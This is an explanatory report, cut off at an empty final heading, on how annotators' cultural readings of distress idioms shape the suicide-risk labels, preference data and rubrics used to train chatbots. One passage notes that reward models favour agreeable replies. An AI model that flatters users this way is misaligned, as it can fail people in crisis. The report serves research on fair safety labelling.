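# How annotators' cultural frames of distress shape chatbot crisis-detection labels

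## What is a crisis-detection label, and how does it reach a chatbot?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini receive messages from people who are thinking about suicide, and their developers train them to recognise those messages and respond with care. This training relies largely on the judgment of human annotators, or raters, who read messages and chatbot replies and give each a label or score. A crisis-detection label records an annotator's judgment of whether a message signals suicide risk or acute distress, and how strongly.

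An annotator's cultural frame of distress is the set of expectations, learned from family, religion, language and profession, about how suffering people talk, what their words mean and what others should do about it. When the annotator's frame differs from the writer's, the annotator may mistake ordinary sorrow for a crisis or fail to recognize a real one. Scattered mistakes of this kind tend to cancel out over a large data set, but a mistake that recurs whenever members of one community use one of their own expressions does not. Collecting more labels from the same annotators only repeats it. Cross-cultural psychiatry studies how expressions of suffering vary, and a branch of computer science studies why annotators disagree. No known study compares annotators' national culture with the suicidality labels in the preference data used to train a chatbot, so the size of any such error can only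 be inferred from these two fields.

Two careful annotators who know the language well can interpret the same message differently. For example, a user whose mother died two years ago might tell a chatbot that they are so tired and only want to be with her again. One annotator might read this as grief, since bereaved people often speak of reunion and the user may simply be tired. The other might read it as a wish to die.

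### Passive and active ideation

Passive suicidal ideation is a wish to be dead, or not to wake up, without thoughts of ending one's life. Active ideation is thinking of ending one's life. Many labelling rubrics take their levels from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a clinical interview that ranks these states by severity. The screening version, the Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2008), has five levels of ideation and a separate question about behaviour.

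| Level | What the person reports |
|---|---|
| 1. Wish to be dead | A wish to be dead or no longer alive, or to fall asleep and not wake up |
| 2. Suicidal thoughts | General thoughts of ending one's life, without method, intent or plan |
| 3. Thoughts with a method | Thoughts of suicide and of some method, without a specific plan or intent to act |
| 4. Intent | Active thoughts and some intention of acting on them, without a specific plan |
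| 5. Intent with a plan | A plan worked out in part or in full, and some intention of carrying it out |
| Behaviour | Anything done, started or prepared toward ending one's life |

Level 1 is passive ideation and the rest are active. The interviewer asks everyone the first two questions. If the answer to the second is yes, the interviewer goes through the remaining levels. If it is no, they skip to the questions about behaviour.

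The scale is well supported by evidence, especially at its highest levels. Its validation paper, *The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), covers three studies: 124 adolescents who had attempted suicide, 312 adolescents with depression, and 237 adults who came to an emergency department for psychiatric reasons. Participants who began at the two highest levels had higher odds of attempting suicide during the study. The message about the dead mother belongs at the bottom of the scale, if it belongs there at all, and the ordering of those lower levels is open to dispute. *An empirical investigation of the distinction between passive and active* (2023) reports a factor analysis in which passive and active thoughts formed two separate but highly correlated factors. The researchers concluded that neither is a milder degree of the other and that every screening should include both. If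 they are right, a rubric that treats passive ideation as a weak form of active ideation is wrong regardless of how annotators apply it.

A larger problem with borrowing the scale is that clinicians use it in conversation, whereas annotators cannot ask the user questions. If the bereaved user were asked directly about thoughts of suicide, a yes or no answer would largely settle the dispute between the two annotators. A labelling rubric keeps the scale's definitions but loses the questions that resolve unclear cases. Translation does not solve this problem. The scale comes from the United States and, according to the systematic review *Instruments to assess suicide risk*, exists in over 100 country-specific language versions, many of them linguistically validated. But a good translation of the question "Have you wished you were dead?" does not show an annotator how speakers of that language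 volunteer the same thought when nobody has asked.

Some clinicians doubt that anyone should assign risk levels at all. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes a global debate about the practice. Someone a clinician marks as low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never voiced, and someone marked as high-risk may no longer be in acute distress and may be harmed in the psychiatric system. A person's risk also rises and falls, sometimes within one conversation, so a correct label can be out of date in minutes.

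### Author, content and reply

Crisis labels can describe the danger to the author, the harmfulness of the content, or the quality of the chatbot's reply. Data sets with similar names often use different kinds of label. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) distinguishes the first two kinds by contrasting a Korean corpus, whose labels run from "illegal" to "harmless", with corpora that grade the danger to the person writing. The Korean labels record the judgment a publisher makes about content.

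For their own data set, a psychiatrist rated the person behind each of 516 English posts from a Reddit crisis forum on four levels. "Indicator" covers passing mentions of suicide and worry about someone else. "Ideation" covers passive ideation or significant distress. "Behavior" covers active ideation with signs such as urgency, and "Attempt" covers a past or imminent attempt or an acute crisis. Each level corresponds to a clinical response, from making resources available to sending for emergency care.

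Whether the two annotators disagree depends on which label they are asked for. They agree about the content, since wanting one's mother is not harmful. They disagree about the user's risk under the Columbia wording, because the message does not mention being dead and only one of them thinks it is implied. They might agree again under the wording of *Beyond the Flag*, because "significant distress" is enough for the Ideation level and the user is plainly worn out, but they would be giving the same label for different reasons. High agreement in one data set is therefore weak evidence of agreement in another whose annotators were asked a different question.

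Labels designed for one purpose can work poorly for another. OpenAI's moderation tool flags content that breaks policy, but Krishnan and colleagues used its scores to measure severity. It separated the lower two levels from the upper two well, with an F1 score of 0.860 (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases caught, and 1 is perfect). Across all four levels, its average F1 was only 0.395. It placed 21 of the 54 Ideation posts and 69 of the 123 Behavior posts in the Attempt category. Ideation, where a message like the invented one would fall, was the hardest level for every method they tried, and two simple classifiers that they trained on the posts never predicted it. The sample is small, and one psychiatrist wrote the rubric, assigned nearly all the labels and wrote the prompt that beat the moderation tool.

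### Three routes into the product

Labels reach a chatbot most directly through a classifier, a model that reads messages and outputs a score for suicide risk. Developers train it on labelled examples until its scores match the labels, then choose a threshold above which the system responds. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described a classifier that scans conversations on Claude.ai. When it flags possible suicidal ideation, or fiction that centres on suicide, a banner appears with sources of human help, including services in the user's country. The company did not say who labelled the training examples. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's summary of Google's policy as of February 2026, Gemini goes further when a prompt scores as high-probability for self-harm or suicide, by redirecting the user to crisis resources and not continuing the conversation.

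If most annotators read messages about joining a dead parent as grief, the classifier learns to score them low, and a user who does mean to die sees no banner. If most annotators read them as a crisis, mourners see a banner on Claude but may lose the conversation on Gemini, which is a worse result of the same labelling error.

Preference data take a less visible route. A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Suppose reply A offers condolences and asks what the mother was like, while reply B asks whether the user is thinking of ending their life and gives a helpline. The annotator who reads grief finds B jarring and picks A. The annotator who reads a wish to die finds A negligent and picks B. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. In the usual design it gives each reply a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that

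P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

matches what the raters chose. The more often they prefer A, the wider the gap between the scores. The chatbot then practises, through reinforcement learning, to produce replies that score highly. Anthropic wrote that it rewards Claude for appropriate answers on suicide and self-harm, and that human preference data partly define "appropriate", alongside data the company generates from its own thinking about Claude's character.

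On this route, nobody has to record whether the user is at risk. That judgment is implicit in a choice that might equally reflect taste or manners, so an auditor looking for mislabelled suicidality may find no column of risk labels to check. Factors other than culture also influence the choice. Reward models trained on human feedback favour agreeable replies, as Saltz and Leibowicz note, and the gentle reply A may start with an advantage among raters of every background.

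The last of the three is the rubric. Experts write down what a good reply must do, and clinicians or an automated judge (another language model) score replies against those criteria. Transluce, an independent evaluator, published an example in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model variants, and automated judges scored 14 behaviours that it had defined with over 30 clinical experts. Transluce names four organisations that those experts come from, including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, and all four are American.

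A rubric shapes the chatbot when a developer uses the scores to decide what to train or release. If a criterion requires the chatbot to respond to "expressed suicidal intent", someone has to decide whether a user who says they want to be with their mother has expressed it. Two clinicians may decide differently, and the data will then show their disagreement. A single automated judge is likely to decide the same way nearly every time, so its scores won't show that the case is ambiguous.

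These routes are documented. That an annotator's cultural reading travels along them is an inference from how the training works.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a real crisis labelled as no crisis, and a false alarm is an ordinary message labelled as a crisis. Lowering a classifier's threshold reduces misses but adds many false alarms, because crisis messages are rare. OpenAI has estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages signal suicidal thoughts, which is 500 in a million. If a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it finds 475, misses 25, and raises 9,995 false alarms, about 21 for every crisis it finds.

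Misses and false alarms both do harm. Krishnan and colleagues write that after a miss, the short period in which intervention saves lives may pass. A false alarm can lead to an unwarranted emergency contact or take away the one place where someone felt safe talking, and it may deter them from seeking help later. False alarms also wear out the people who check the flags. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Companies adjust the balance between the two errors over time. In a post on helping people when they need it most, OpenAI wrote that it had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was tuning the thresholds.

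Tuning does little to correct a systematic error. In the example above, all 25 misses could come from one community whose way of speaking the annotators mistook for grief. The classifier would catch 95% of crises overall but none from that community. If the same annotators labelled the test messages, those 25 would not count as misses, and the developer would measure a catch rate of 100%.

### OpenAI's account of October 2025

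OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the fullest public description of how one company does this work. The company writes detailed guides, called taxonomies, that set out the properties of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies. It draws on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them contributed to the research by writing ideal replies, analysing or rating the model's replies, or giving general advice. The 60 countries refer to the whole network, and OpenAI did not break down the 170 by country or say in which languages they rated.

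Clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether a reply was desirable. This much disagreement matters for the choice of annotators, but the figure does not measure how often clinicians would agree that a given user was at risk.

OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, which Krishnan and colleagues put at over 1.2 million people. It estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Only the message estimate includes implicit indicators. The bereaved user's message contains nothing explicit, so under any reading it would not by itself place the user in the 0.15%. It would count toward the 0.05% only if the taxonomy accepted it as implicit. The user estimate would therefore make a community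 that speaks of death indirectly look healthier than it is.

OpenAI reported that clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model, in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Automated tests scored the new model as 91% compliant with the desired behaviour, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. But OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance. If a taxonomy leaves out an expression of distress, the model won't learn it from that taxonomy, and a test built on the same taxonomy won't cover it. OpenAI gave no results by language or country, so outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened.

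### Disclosures since then

Later publications discuss context more than culture. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to a later one in rare, high-risk cases. Clinicians advised on when to create them. With the update, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across separate ones. Such notes could help interpret the invented message by showing whether the user spent last week planning a memorial or saying goodbye to friends. They could also carry a misreading forward, since a model selects what to include.

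Anthropic's post of December 2025 came closer to the problem, because its tests of single messages included ambiguous ones, such as "indirect expressions of distress", as well as clearly dangerous and harmless requests. Its three newest models responded appropriately to clear risk 98.6% to 99.3% of the time and almost never refused a harmless request. The post gives no score for the ambiguous group, which includes the bereaved user. Google has disclosed less about detection; Saltz and Leibowicz found a safety filter for "dangerous" content and the redirection policy. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave Transluce special access to compare their chatbot apps with the developer versions, and OpenAI and Anthropic also shared anonymised data on how people use their chatbots for mental health support. Transluce found that recent models were much better with users in obvious crisis but still uneven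 in less clear-cut cases.

Meanwhile, more now depends on detection. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that parents already receive safety notifications about their teenagers and that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. In October, Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) covered a report that the alerts for teenagers had not worked. An alert can fail after a correct detection, so the report alone is not evidence of bad labels.

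None of these company posts gives results by language or country. Saltz and Leibowicz acknowledge that the Partnership on AI primer draws mainly on English-language, largely American material. They also cite a World Health Organization figure that 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* that local evidence on AI tools can be limited in those countries.

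### When the definition becomes a legal question

In California, the wording of a label can now have legal consequences. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated interactions. It excludes customer-service bots and some others. An operator must maintain a protocol that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal ideation, and must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

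The statute does not define suicidal ideation or name a scale for measuring it. Under the Columbia definitions, a wish to be dead is the first level of ideation, so a user who expresses one should get a referral. An operator whose rubric starts at active thoughts would not send it. The two annotators disagreed about whether the bereaved user had "expressed" ideation, and a court could now have to decide that question. Krishnan and colleagues argue that the law is turning the distinction between passive distress and active planning into a compliance requirement. That goes further than the text, which requires measurement of ideation but does not mention degrees of it. So far companies have read the requirement for evidence-based methods loosely. Anthropic's published protocol lists in-house expertise, outside consultation, "evidence-based frameworks" and industry best practice as evidence-based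 methods, but does not name an instrument.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have required them to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and to submit to independent audits. Under the final text, a classifier that misses more people produces a lower referral count. The reports may contain only the items the statute lists, which do not include a breakdown by language.

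## How do people in different cultures express distress and suicidal thoughts?

The two readers of the message about the dead mother disagreed, even though it contained no expression that an English speaker would need explained. Many messages are harder to interpret because the writer's community has its own ways of expressing suffering, which the reader may not know. Anthropologists call these idioms of distress. The term comes from a 1981 paper by Mark Nichter on high-caste women in rural South India who had few chances to seek counsel outside the household.

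An idiom of distress can be a phrase, a bodily complaint or a change in behaviour. Among the Brahmin women, attention to cleanliness could be one. People in many countries clean more or less when they are unhappy, but these women's purity rules were tied to their identity, so neglecting them meant something different from an American neglecting housework. Nichter thought that researchers spent too much effort cataloguing striking customs, such as spirit possession, and too little asking why a particular person chose one form of expression over others. The choice depends partly on how relatives and healers respond, because their response, or lack of one, affects how the sufferer feels and what they try next.

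Nichter later worked on psychiatric wards in Hawaii and concluded that clinicians should look for idioms in every patient, not only in "cultural others". His 2010 paper *Idioms of Distress Revisited* lists examples such as asking for medicines, seeking one diagnostic test after another, smoking more, and using psychiatric terms such as depression or PTSD to describe one's own state. Some of these would appear in a chatbot's logs. A user who asks for the fourth time whether a blood test could be wrong may be expressing fear about much more than the test. Nichter writes that idioms can express anything from mild stress to suffering so deep that a person can no longer function. An annotator who recognises an idiom therefore knows that something may be wrong, but still has to judge how serious it is.

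*Expressions of psychological distress in Sierra Leone* (Horn, Sesay and colleagues, 2020) restates a warning to researchers from the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman that finding the same phenomenon in two cultures does not show that it means the same thing in both. In Sierra Leone, during the Ebola outbreak that began in 2014, "excessive" hand-washing and fear of touching other people could look like symptoms, but they helped people stay alive. Horn and colleagues also cite a review of research on post-traumatic stress outside North America and Europe. Most of the studies in it measured symptoms from a ready-made list, without checking whether those symptoms mattered locally or whether the list left out others that did.

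DSM-5, American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, has adopted part of this work under the heading "cultural concepts of distress", which it defines as ways that groups "experience, understand, and communicate suffering". These include idioms of distress, local explanations of illness, and cultural syndromes, which are ailments that a community recognises as a typical pattern. One complaint can fit more than one of these categories. Nichter describes some Indian women who complain of vaginal discharge to make their unhappiness known. Others are distressed by the same condition but hide it because neighbours associate it with infidelity, so for them it is not an idiom of distress.

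English speakers also use idioms to describe distress. For example, a depression questionnaire from the United States, which researchers translated for use in northern Uganda, includes an item on whether the respondent could "shake off the blues". White, Fay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Communication about distress and well-being* that none of the nine concepts in the DSM-5 glossary is an English term, which gives the false impression that English speakers describe their suffering in neutral language.

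### Four idioms and their links to suicide

Shona speakers in Zimbabwe use *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", for both a symptom and a cause of emotional illness. *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa* says that more than 130 studies from around the world have reported some version of the phrase, though few aimed to study it systematically. *Thinking Too Much*, by Backe, Bosire and colleagues, reviews its use in sub-Saharan Africa, where it conveys a disquiet that can affect a person's mind, body and social life.

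"Thinking a lot" overlaps only loosely with the clinical categories of depression and anxiety. Khwe people who "think a lot" are thinking about personal troubles and about the unemployment and poverty that their community shares. Claudius, Shino and colleagues (2022) note in *Still Standing Inside* that the researchers who worked with the Khwe advised against treating it as an illness. The overlap with depression is a reason to ask people who use the phrase about suicide, but it does not show how often they would report suicidal thoughts.

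An *ataque de nervios*, or attack of nerves, is an episode of intense upset in which a person feels out of control, often after a death, an accident or a quarrel in the family. The person may tremble, scream, cry, become aggressive or feel detached from themselves. In *Ataque de nervios*, Roche-Miranda, Subervi-Vázquez and Martinez (2023) report that 7–15% of Latino adults have one at some time in their lives, and describe it as a culturally normal response to overwhelming stress. People usually return quickly to their ordinary level of functioning, and some feel better afterwards.

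The clinical category closest to the *ataque de nervios* is the panic attack, which requires at least four of 13 listed symptoms and a peak within ten minutes. Only some *ataques* meet that definition, but many Puerto Ricans call most of their panic attacks *ataques*.

The idiom *ataque de nervios* has the clearest numerical link to suicidality. In *Ataque de nervios as a marker of social and psychiatric vulnerability*, Guarnaccia, Lewis-Fernandez and colleagues (2010) analysed a nationally representative sample of 2,554 Latinos in the United States. According to Roche-Miranda and colleagues' summary, people who reported an *ataque* were five times more likely to have suicidal symptoms than the Latino sample as a whole, and 80% of them had met the criteria for some psychiatric disorder during their lives.

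Part of that association comes from the definition, because the current edition of the manual, DSM-5-TR, lists suicidal behaviour as a possible symptom of an *ataque*. An older description that Guarnaccia quotes from DSM-IV adds that suicidal gestures are prominent in some *ataques* and absent from others. The figure is also relative. If 4% of the whole sample had suicidal symptoms (an invented number), 20% of those with an *ataque* would have them. In that case, an annotator who labelled every mention of an *ataque* as a crisis would be wrong four times out of five, while one who dismissed every mention as ordinary drama would overlook a group at much higher risk.

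In Bangladesh, the English word "tension" has become an everyday Bangla term. For *Tension and Other Idioms of Distress Among Slum Dwelling Young Men* (2021), Wahid, Sarker and colleagues interviewed 60 men aged 18 to 29 in a Dhaka slum. In pilot interviews they had asked about sadness and worry in Bangla, but the men kept saying "tension", so the team rebuilt the interview around that word.

The men distinguished common tension (*shadharon*) from bad or excessive tension (*kharap* or *otirikto*). Common tension included nerves before a football match and worry about a girlfriend whose phone was switched off. Some thought nobody could succeed in life without it. Bad tension brought lasting sadness, hopelessness and loss of pleasure, which a clinician might diagnose as depression. One kind could grow into the other, and a man could have both at once for different reasons.

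Many of the interviewees said they often had intrusive thoughts or fantasies of wanting their lives to end, though most of these men said they did not plan to attempt suicide. A few of the most distressed had attempted suicide or harmed themselves. The interviews can't show how common these experiences are, because the researchers deliberately recruited more men from the severely distressed group. One case shows that a standard measure and a person's own words can differ. A 25-year-old said he felt like he wanted to die and had stopped working for four months. He had scored 9 on a general distress questionnaire, and in Bangladesh only scores above 11 suggest a disorder. The score came from an earlier survey, so he may have become worse before the interview.

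The word "tension" has a different emphasis elsewhere in the region. In *Tension Among Women in North India*, Weaver found that urban women used it for a condition marked by sudden anger, irritation, rumination and sleeplessness, often after conflict at home. An annotator from Delhi might therefore confidently misread a message from Dhaka. An American annotator could do worse, since in American English the word suggests tight muscles or social awkwardness.

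*Dusukasi* means "crying heart" in Bambara, the main language of southern Mali. Lasater, Beebe and colleagues (2018), in *Dusukasi—The Heart That Cries*, asked pregnant women, recent mothers and health workers in one rural district to list the problems women face around childbirth, then interviewed them about the terms they used. In their answers, difficulties (*gèlèya*) lead to pain (*tôôrô*), pain leads to worry (*hamin*), and long-lasting worry leads to *dusukasi*, the peak of distress.

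A woman can "feel" *dusukasi*, meaning she is sad about something sad, without "having" it. Having it is a serious condition that involves exhaustion, rumination, withdrawal and poor concentration, and it shares many of these features with depression. Participants said that it could end in death or suicide if a woman's troubles went unresolved, but the researchers did not measure how often that happens. They also acknowledge that meanings may have changed in translation from Bambara to French and then to English.

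Speakers in both Dhaka and rural Mali mark severity with a small word beside the idiom, such as "common" or "excessive", or "feeling" or "having". Malian women similarly distinguish "small" from "big" *hamin*. A translation that keeps the noun but drops the qualifier would lose the information an annotator needs to choose a severity level.

### A cultural model of suicide

Idioms are one of several ways culture affects suicide. In 2010 the psychologist Joyce Chu and colleagues collected 240 culturally specific findings about suicide from North American research and grouped 228 of them (95%) under four factors. *Cultural Considerations in Suicide Risk Assessment with Immigrant and Refugee Populations* (Sadri-Gerrior, Shivakumar and Rouleau, 2026) uses this four-factor model to review clinical practice in Canada. The table pairs each factor with an invented message.

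| Factor | What it covers | A message it might help to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural sanctions | How acceptable suicide is in the community, and what counts as shameful | "God would not forgive me, but I am tired of waking up" |
| Idioms of distress | Whether and how people express suicidality, and which warning signs others can see | "My chest is heavy and I can't eat" |
| Minority stress | Discrimination, disadvantage and the strain of adapting to another society | "I'm a foreigner here and a foreigner in my parents' village" |
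| Social discord | Conflict with family, community or friends, or the loss of those ties | "My father hasn't spoken to me since the exam results" |

Only the first message comes near the lowest level of the Columbia scale, and only if the annotator reads "tired of waking up" as a wish not to wake. The others contain no suicidal thoughts but describe circumstances that may raise a person's risk. Which circumstances matter most seems to differ between groups. In American studies, family conflict is the kind of discord most associated with suicide risk among people of Asian or Latino background, while informal social ties and relations with extended family are especially predictive among people of African descent.

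The 95% figure measures how completely four broad categories cover the published findings, not how well they predict suicide or how often a given phrase precedes an attempt. The findings also come from North America, so they mostly describe minorities there and may not hold for people in Dhaka or Bamako.

Sanctions, idioms and discord can overlap in a single sentence, such as "my family would be better off without me". When a depressed person says this, Western therapists usually treat the belief as a distortion to correct. Ruan, Qian and Lin (2026), in *The imperative for culturally specific suicide prevention models beyond the Western gaze*, argue that in East Asia the same sentence may be a moral judgment about real debts or unmet duties to parents. They still regard feeling like a burden as a risk factor. In their view, an annotator should take the sentence seriously in either setting,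 but a chatbot that replies "that isn't true, your family needs you" may fail an East Asian user by dismissing an obligation the user considers real.

Ruan and colleagues also warn against waiting for signs of mental illness. About 90% of people who die by suicide have a diagnosable disorder, but impulsive suicide by people with no psychiatric history is, they write, highly prevalent in East Asia, often after a failed exam or a family conflict. A message in such a case might mention only the exam. The paper is an essay, and it contrasts "Western" and "East Asian" risk models without fitting either to data.

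### Suicidal thoughts that people hide or voice indirectly

Some people who think about suicide tell nobody, and clinicians call them hidden ideators. Sadri-Gerrior and colleagues report that members of minority groups can be less likely to disclose negative feelings. Shame is the usual explanation. Ruan and colleagues quote a Chinese saying, *jia chou bu ke wai yang*, which means that a family should not air its ugliness outside. Someone who follows it would be ashamed both of being in distress and of asking for help.

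*You wished the ground would open and swallow you up* (Polzer, Rohs and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same about Asian American and Pacific Islander veterans of the US armed forces, whose suicide rate rose from 10.8 to 31.6 per 100,000 between 2001 and 2021. The researchers interviewed 14 experts, mostly clinicians and researchers, ten of whom identified as Asian American or Pacific Islander. Several said that veterans might hide suicidal thoughts, sometimes even from their family, to avoid dishonouring it. Only two of the 14 were veterans, so the study records professionals' observations rather than veterans' accounts of themselves.

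Concealment and indirect wording cause different problems for labelling. No annotator can detect suicidal thinking from the text if the user hides every sign of it, but a better-informed annotator could catch a sign given in an unfamiliar form. It is also unclear whether people conceal as much from a chatbot as they do in a clinic. They may confide more when no relative or neighbour can find out, while still using the expressions they grew up with.

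Religion can affect what people do and what they are willing to say. Sadri-Gerrior and colleagues describe how acceptable suicide is in a person's religious tradition as a strong predictor of suicidality. A psychologist interviewed by Polzer and colleagues contrasted the Christian threat of hell with the idea in some East Asian cultures that suicide is an honourable way out for someone who has tried everything. Where a faith or legal code condemns suicide, people have a further reason to avoid naming it. They might instead pray for God to take them, or say that they are ready to go. Both would count as passive ideation if meant literally, but devout or elderly people also say these things without being in any danger.

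These clinical accounts do not establish how often such wishes stand in for active suicidal thoughts, but a remark from Mali shows how hard they can be to interpret. Explaining how *dusukasi* can end in suicide, an 18-year-old told Lasater and colleagues what some mothers say to their children: "I am going to go." When the children grow up, the mother continues, people will tell them where she is, and that is better than showing them her grave. The researchers present this as evidence about death and suicide, but out of context it could equally mean that the woman will leave her marriage in order to survive it. The interview does not establish whether the women speak this way because Islam, the majority religion in Mali, forbids suicide.

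### Bodily complaints and the dispute over somatisation

The experts on Asian American and Pacific Islander veterans said that these veterans often express distress, including suicidality, as physical complaints. A veteran might mention headaches or stomach trouble, or say "I'm tired all the time". One psychologist described patients who arrived only after a heart or eye specialist had found nothing wrong. The bereaved user in the earlier example also said they were tired. An annotator who knew of this pattern might give the word more weight, though tiredness has many possible causes, including an underactive thyroid, as one of the experts noted.

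Psychiatrists call the expression of distress through the body somatisation, and have long associated it with Chinese patients. They disagree about what needs explaining, but the traditional view is that Chinese patients report unusually many bodily symptoms. One explanation is stigma, because it is more respectable to report a headache than despair. Roche-Miranda and colleagues mention the same hypothesis for ethnic minorities more generally, and note that Puerto Ricans have also reported more bodily symptoms in surveys. Some of the veterans' experts favoured another explanation, that patients have less practice in naming emotions.

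Ruan and colleagues reject the idea that bodily complaints are mainly a strategy. Chinese medicine treats emotion as occurring in the body, so a patient who reports a tight chest is describing the suffering as they experience it. Nichter reports a similar objection from Lee and colleagues, that calling such expressions idioms or metaphors makes the sensation seem unreal. Haitian Creole has *kè serè*, a tight or bound heart, and Nepali has *man dukhne*, pain in the heart-mind, which White and colleagues cite as the closest Nepali phrase to depression. Readers lose the sensation if they translate these phrases as "sad", but may mistake them for symptoms of heart disease if they take them literally.

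The opposing view is that Western patients are the unusual ones, because they report so many psychological symptoms. Western therapy trains people to examine and describe their feelings, and the main diagnostic instruments come from societies where patients already talk that way. Someone raised in such a society may say "I feel worthless" as readily as another person says "my chest hurts". If so, calling the Chinese habit somatisation makes the Western habit seem like the neutral way to describe distress.

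If Chinese patients reported an average of six bodily and four psychological symptoms, and Canadian patients reported four bodily and six psychological symptoms, these averages alone could not show which group was the exception. It would help to know whether the groups differ more in bodily or psychological symptoms, and whether those differences shrink when a clinician asks about every symptom directly. If Chinese patients readily acknowledge sadness when asked, the difference lies mostly in what people volunteer.

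Annotators assigning crisis labels have little to go on beyond what people volunteer. On both views, then, an annotator who expects psychological language will underrate a message about physical symptoms. The views differ over the remedy. On the traditional view, annotators need to learn that some users express emotional distress as physical complaints. If the opposing view is right, a rubric that treats explicit talk of feelings as the normal sign of distress makes one culture's habit the standard.

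### Words for death that express something else

The reverse mistake is to hear a crisis in an expression that uses words about death figuratively. A Malian midwife told Lasater and colleagues that when a woman's heart is in pain, "your body becomes dead", meaning that she is exhausted and cannot work. A young woman in the same study said that *dusukasi* "risks to kill all of the women here", describing how hard their lives were. The English phrase in Polzer and colleagues' title, about wishing that the ground would open and swallow you up, describes shame, though taken literally it is a wish to vanish into the earth.

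Other expressions that mention death are cheerful or loving. English speakers say "I'm dead" when something is funny, and "I'm dying to see that film" when they are eager to see it. In Levantine Arabic, a parent may call a child *tuʾburni*, "may you bury me", which expresses love as a hope of dying before the child. That endearment might meet the first level of the Columbia scale, a wish to be dead, if the level is read literally.

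People who grew up with these expressions usually understand them, but a reader relying on a dictionary or a machine translation can easily misread them. Familiarity can also cause mistakes, because an annotator who has learned that a phrase is usually harmless may stop checking for exceptions. The young man in Dhaka who said he felt like he wanted to die was using words that many people use about a bad day at work, but he had not been to work for months.

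### Why a list of phrases can become a stereotype

Many researchers who study idioms would object to giving annotators a list of idioms and their meanings. Kirmayer and Young write, in a passage that Nichter quotes with full agreement, that the meanings people express through idioms are "often fragmentary, tentative, and even contradictory". Speakers negotiate these meanings as they go, partly in response to how others react.

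Idioms of distress also change over time. Among Quechua speakers in Peru, expressions that once recalled colonial violence now also convey poverty and insecurity, and a newer word borrowed from Spanish, *traumadu*, describes children with learning difficulties and young people who behave badly. Nichter adds that doctors and drug companies introduce new idioms by publicising new diagnoses. An entry in a list of idioms could therefore be out of date within a few years.

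Some places may have no shared set of terms for distress. Horn and colleagues interviewed 75 people across five districts of Sierra Leone and identified 30 signs of distress. They then asked 12 knowledgeable community members to group the signs that tend to occur together and name each group. The only consistent name was *crase*, "crazy", which covered psychosis and a wide range of other signs. People used many overlapping terms for mild and moderate distress and had no agreed name for it.

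Even for a well-studied idiom of distress such as *ataques*, studies disagree about who is likely to use it. A 1987 survey in Puerto Rico found *ataques* more common among women over 45 who had not finished high school, were out of work and were no longer married. The later national study in the United States also found more among women who were no longer married, but no link with age or education. Roche-Miranda and colleagues examined the records of 121 patients at an anxiety clinic in San Juan and found that having a job and living with a partner were associated with higher odds of an *ataque*, and more education with lower odds. Clinic patients differ from the general population, which may explain some of the disagreement. An annotator who relied on the 1987 profile would therefore have the wrong expectations about who has *ataques* in other groups.

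Broad labels such as "Asian" or "immigrant" obscure large differences within each group. One of the experts on veterans called Asian Americans "the least monolith" of the groups that people treat as one. In Ontario, immigrants overall have a lower suicide rate than long-term residents, but the rate among immigrants from Russia and Sri Lanka is close to that of non-immigrants. Refugees there are more than twice as likely to die by suicide as other immigrants. Ruan and colleagues caution against treating East Asian cultures as monolithic, although their own table of "Western" and "culturally grounded" therapy encourages readers to do so.

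Stereotypes can lead annotators to see suicide risk where there is none, or to miss it where it exists. An annotator who has learned that Chinese people express despair through the body may see suicide risk in a Chinese user's ordinary back pain. If a Puerto Rican user plainly states suicidal intent, an annotator who has learned that Puerto Ricans have *ataques* may dismiss the statement as another *ataque*. Sadri-Gerrior and colleagues call this problem "othering", seeing patients only through their ethnic or cultural identity. They would have clinicians weigh the harm of othering against the risk of missing a sign, which could lead to a death, rather than ignore culture. They would also have clinicians treat each patient as an individual with their own risk profile.

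## Do readers from different backgrounds label the same message differently?

Readers from different backgrounds do label the same message differently, but in the most direct experiment so far the average difference was small. It was larger for ordinary messages than for messages chosen for signs of distress. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) compared ratings of the same Reddit posts by people who shared an identity with the writer, such as being a father or a veteran, and people who did not. The raters all lived in the United States and judged distress, not suicidality. The experiment therefore tests whether a shared background can change this general kind of label, but it can't show how raters in Dhaka and Delhi would label a message about wanting to die.

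### The in-group advantage

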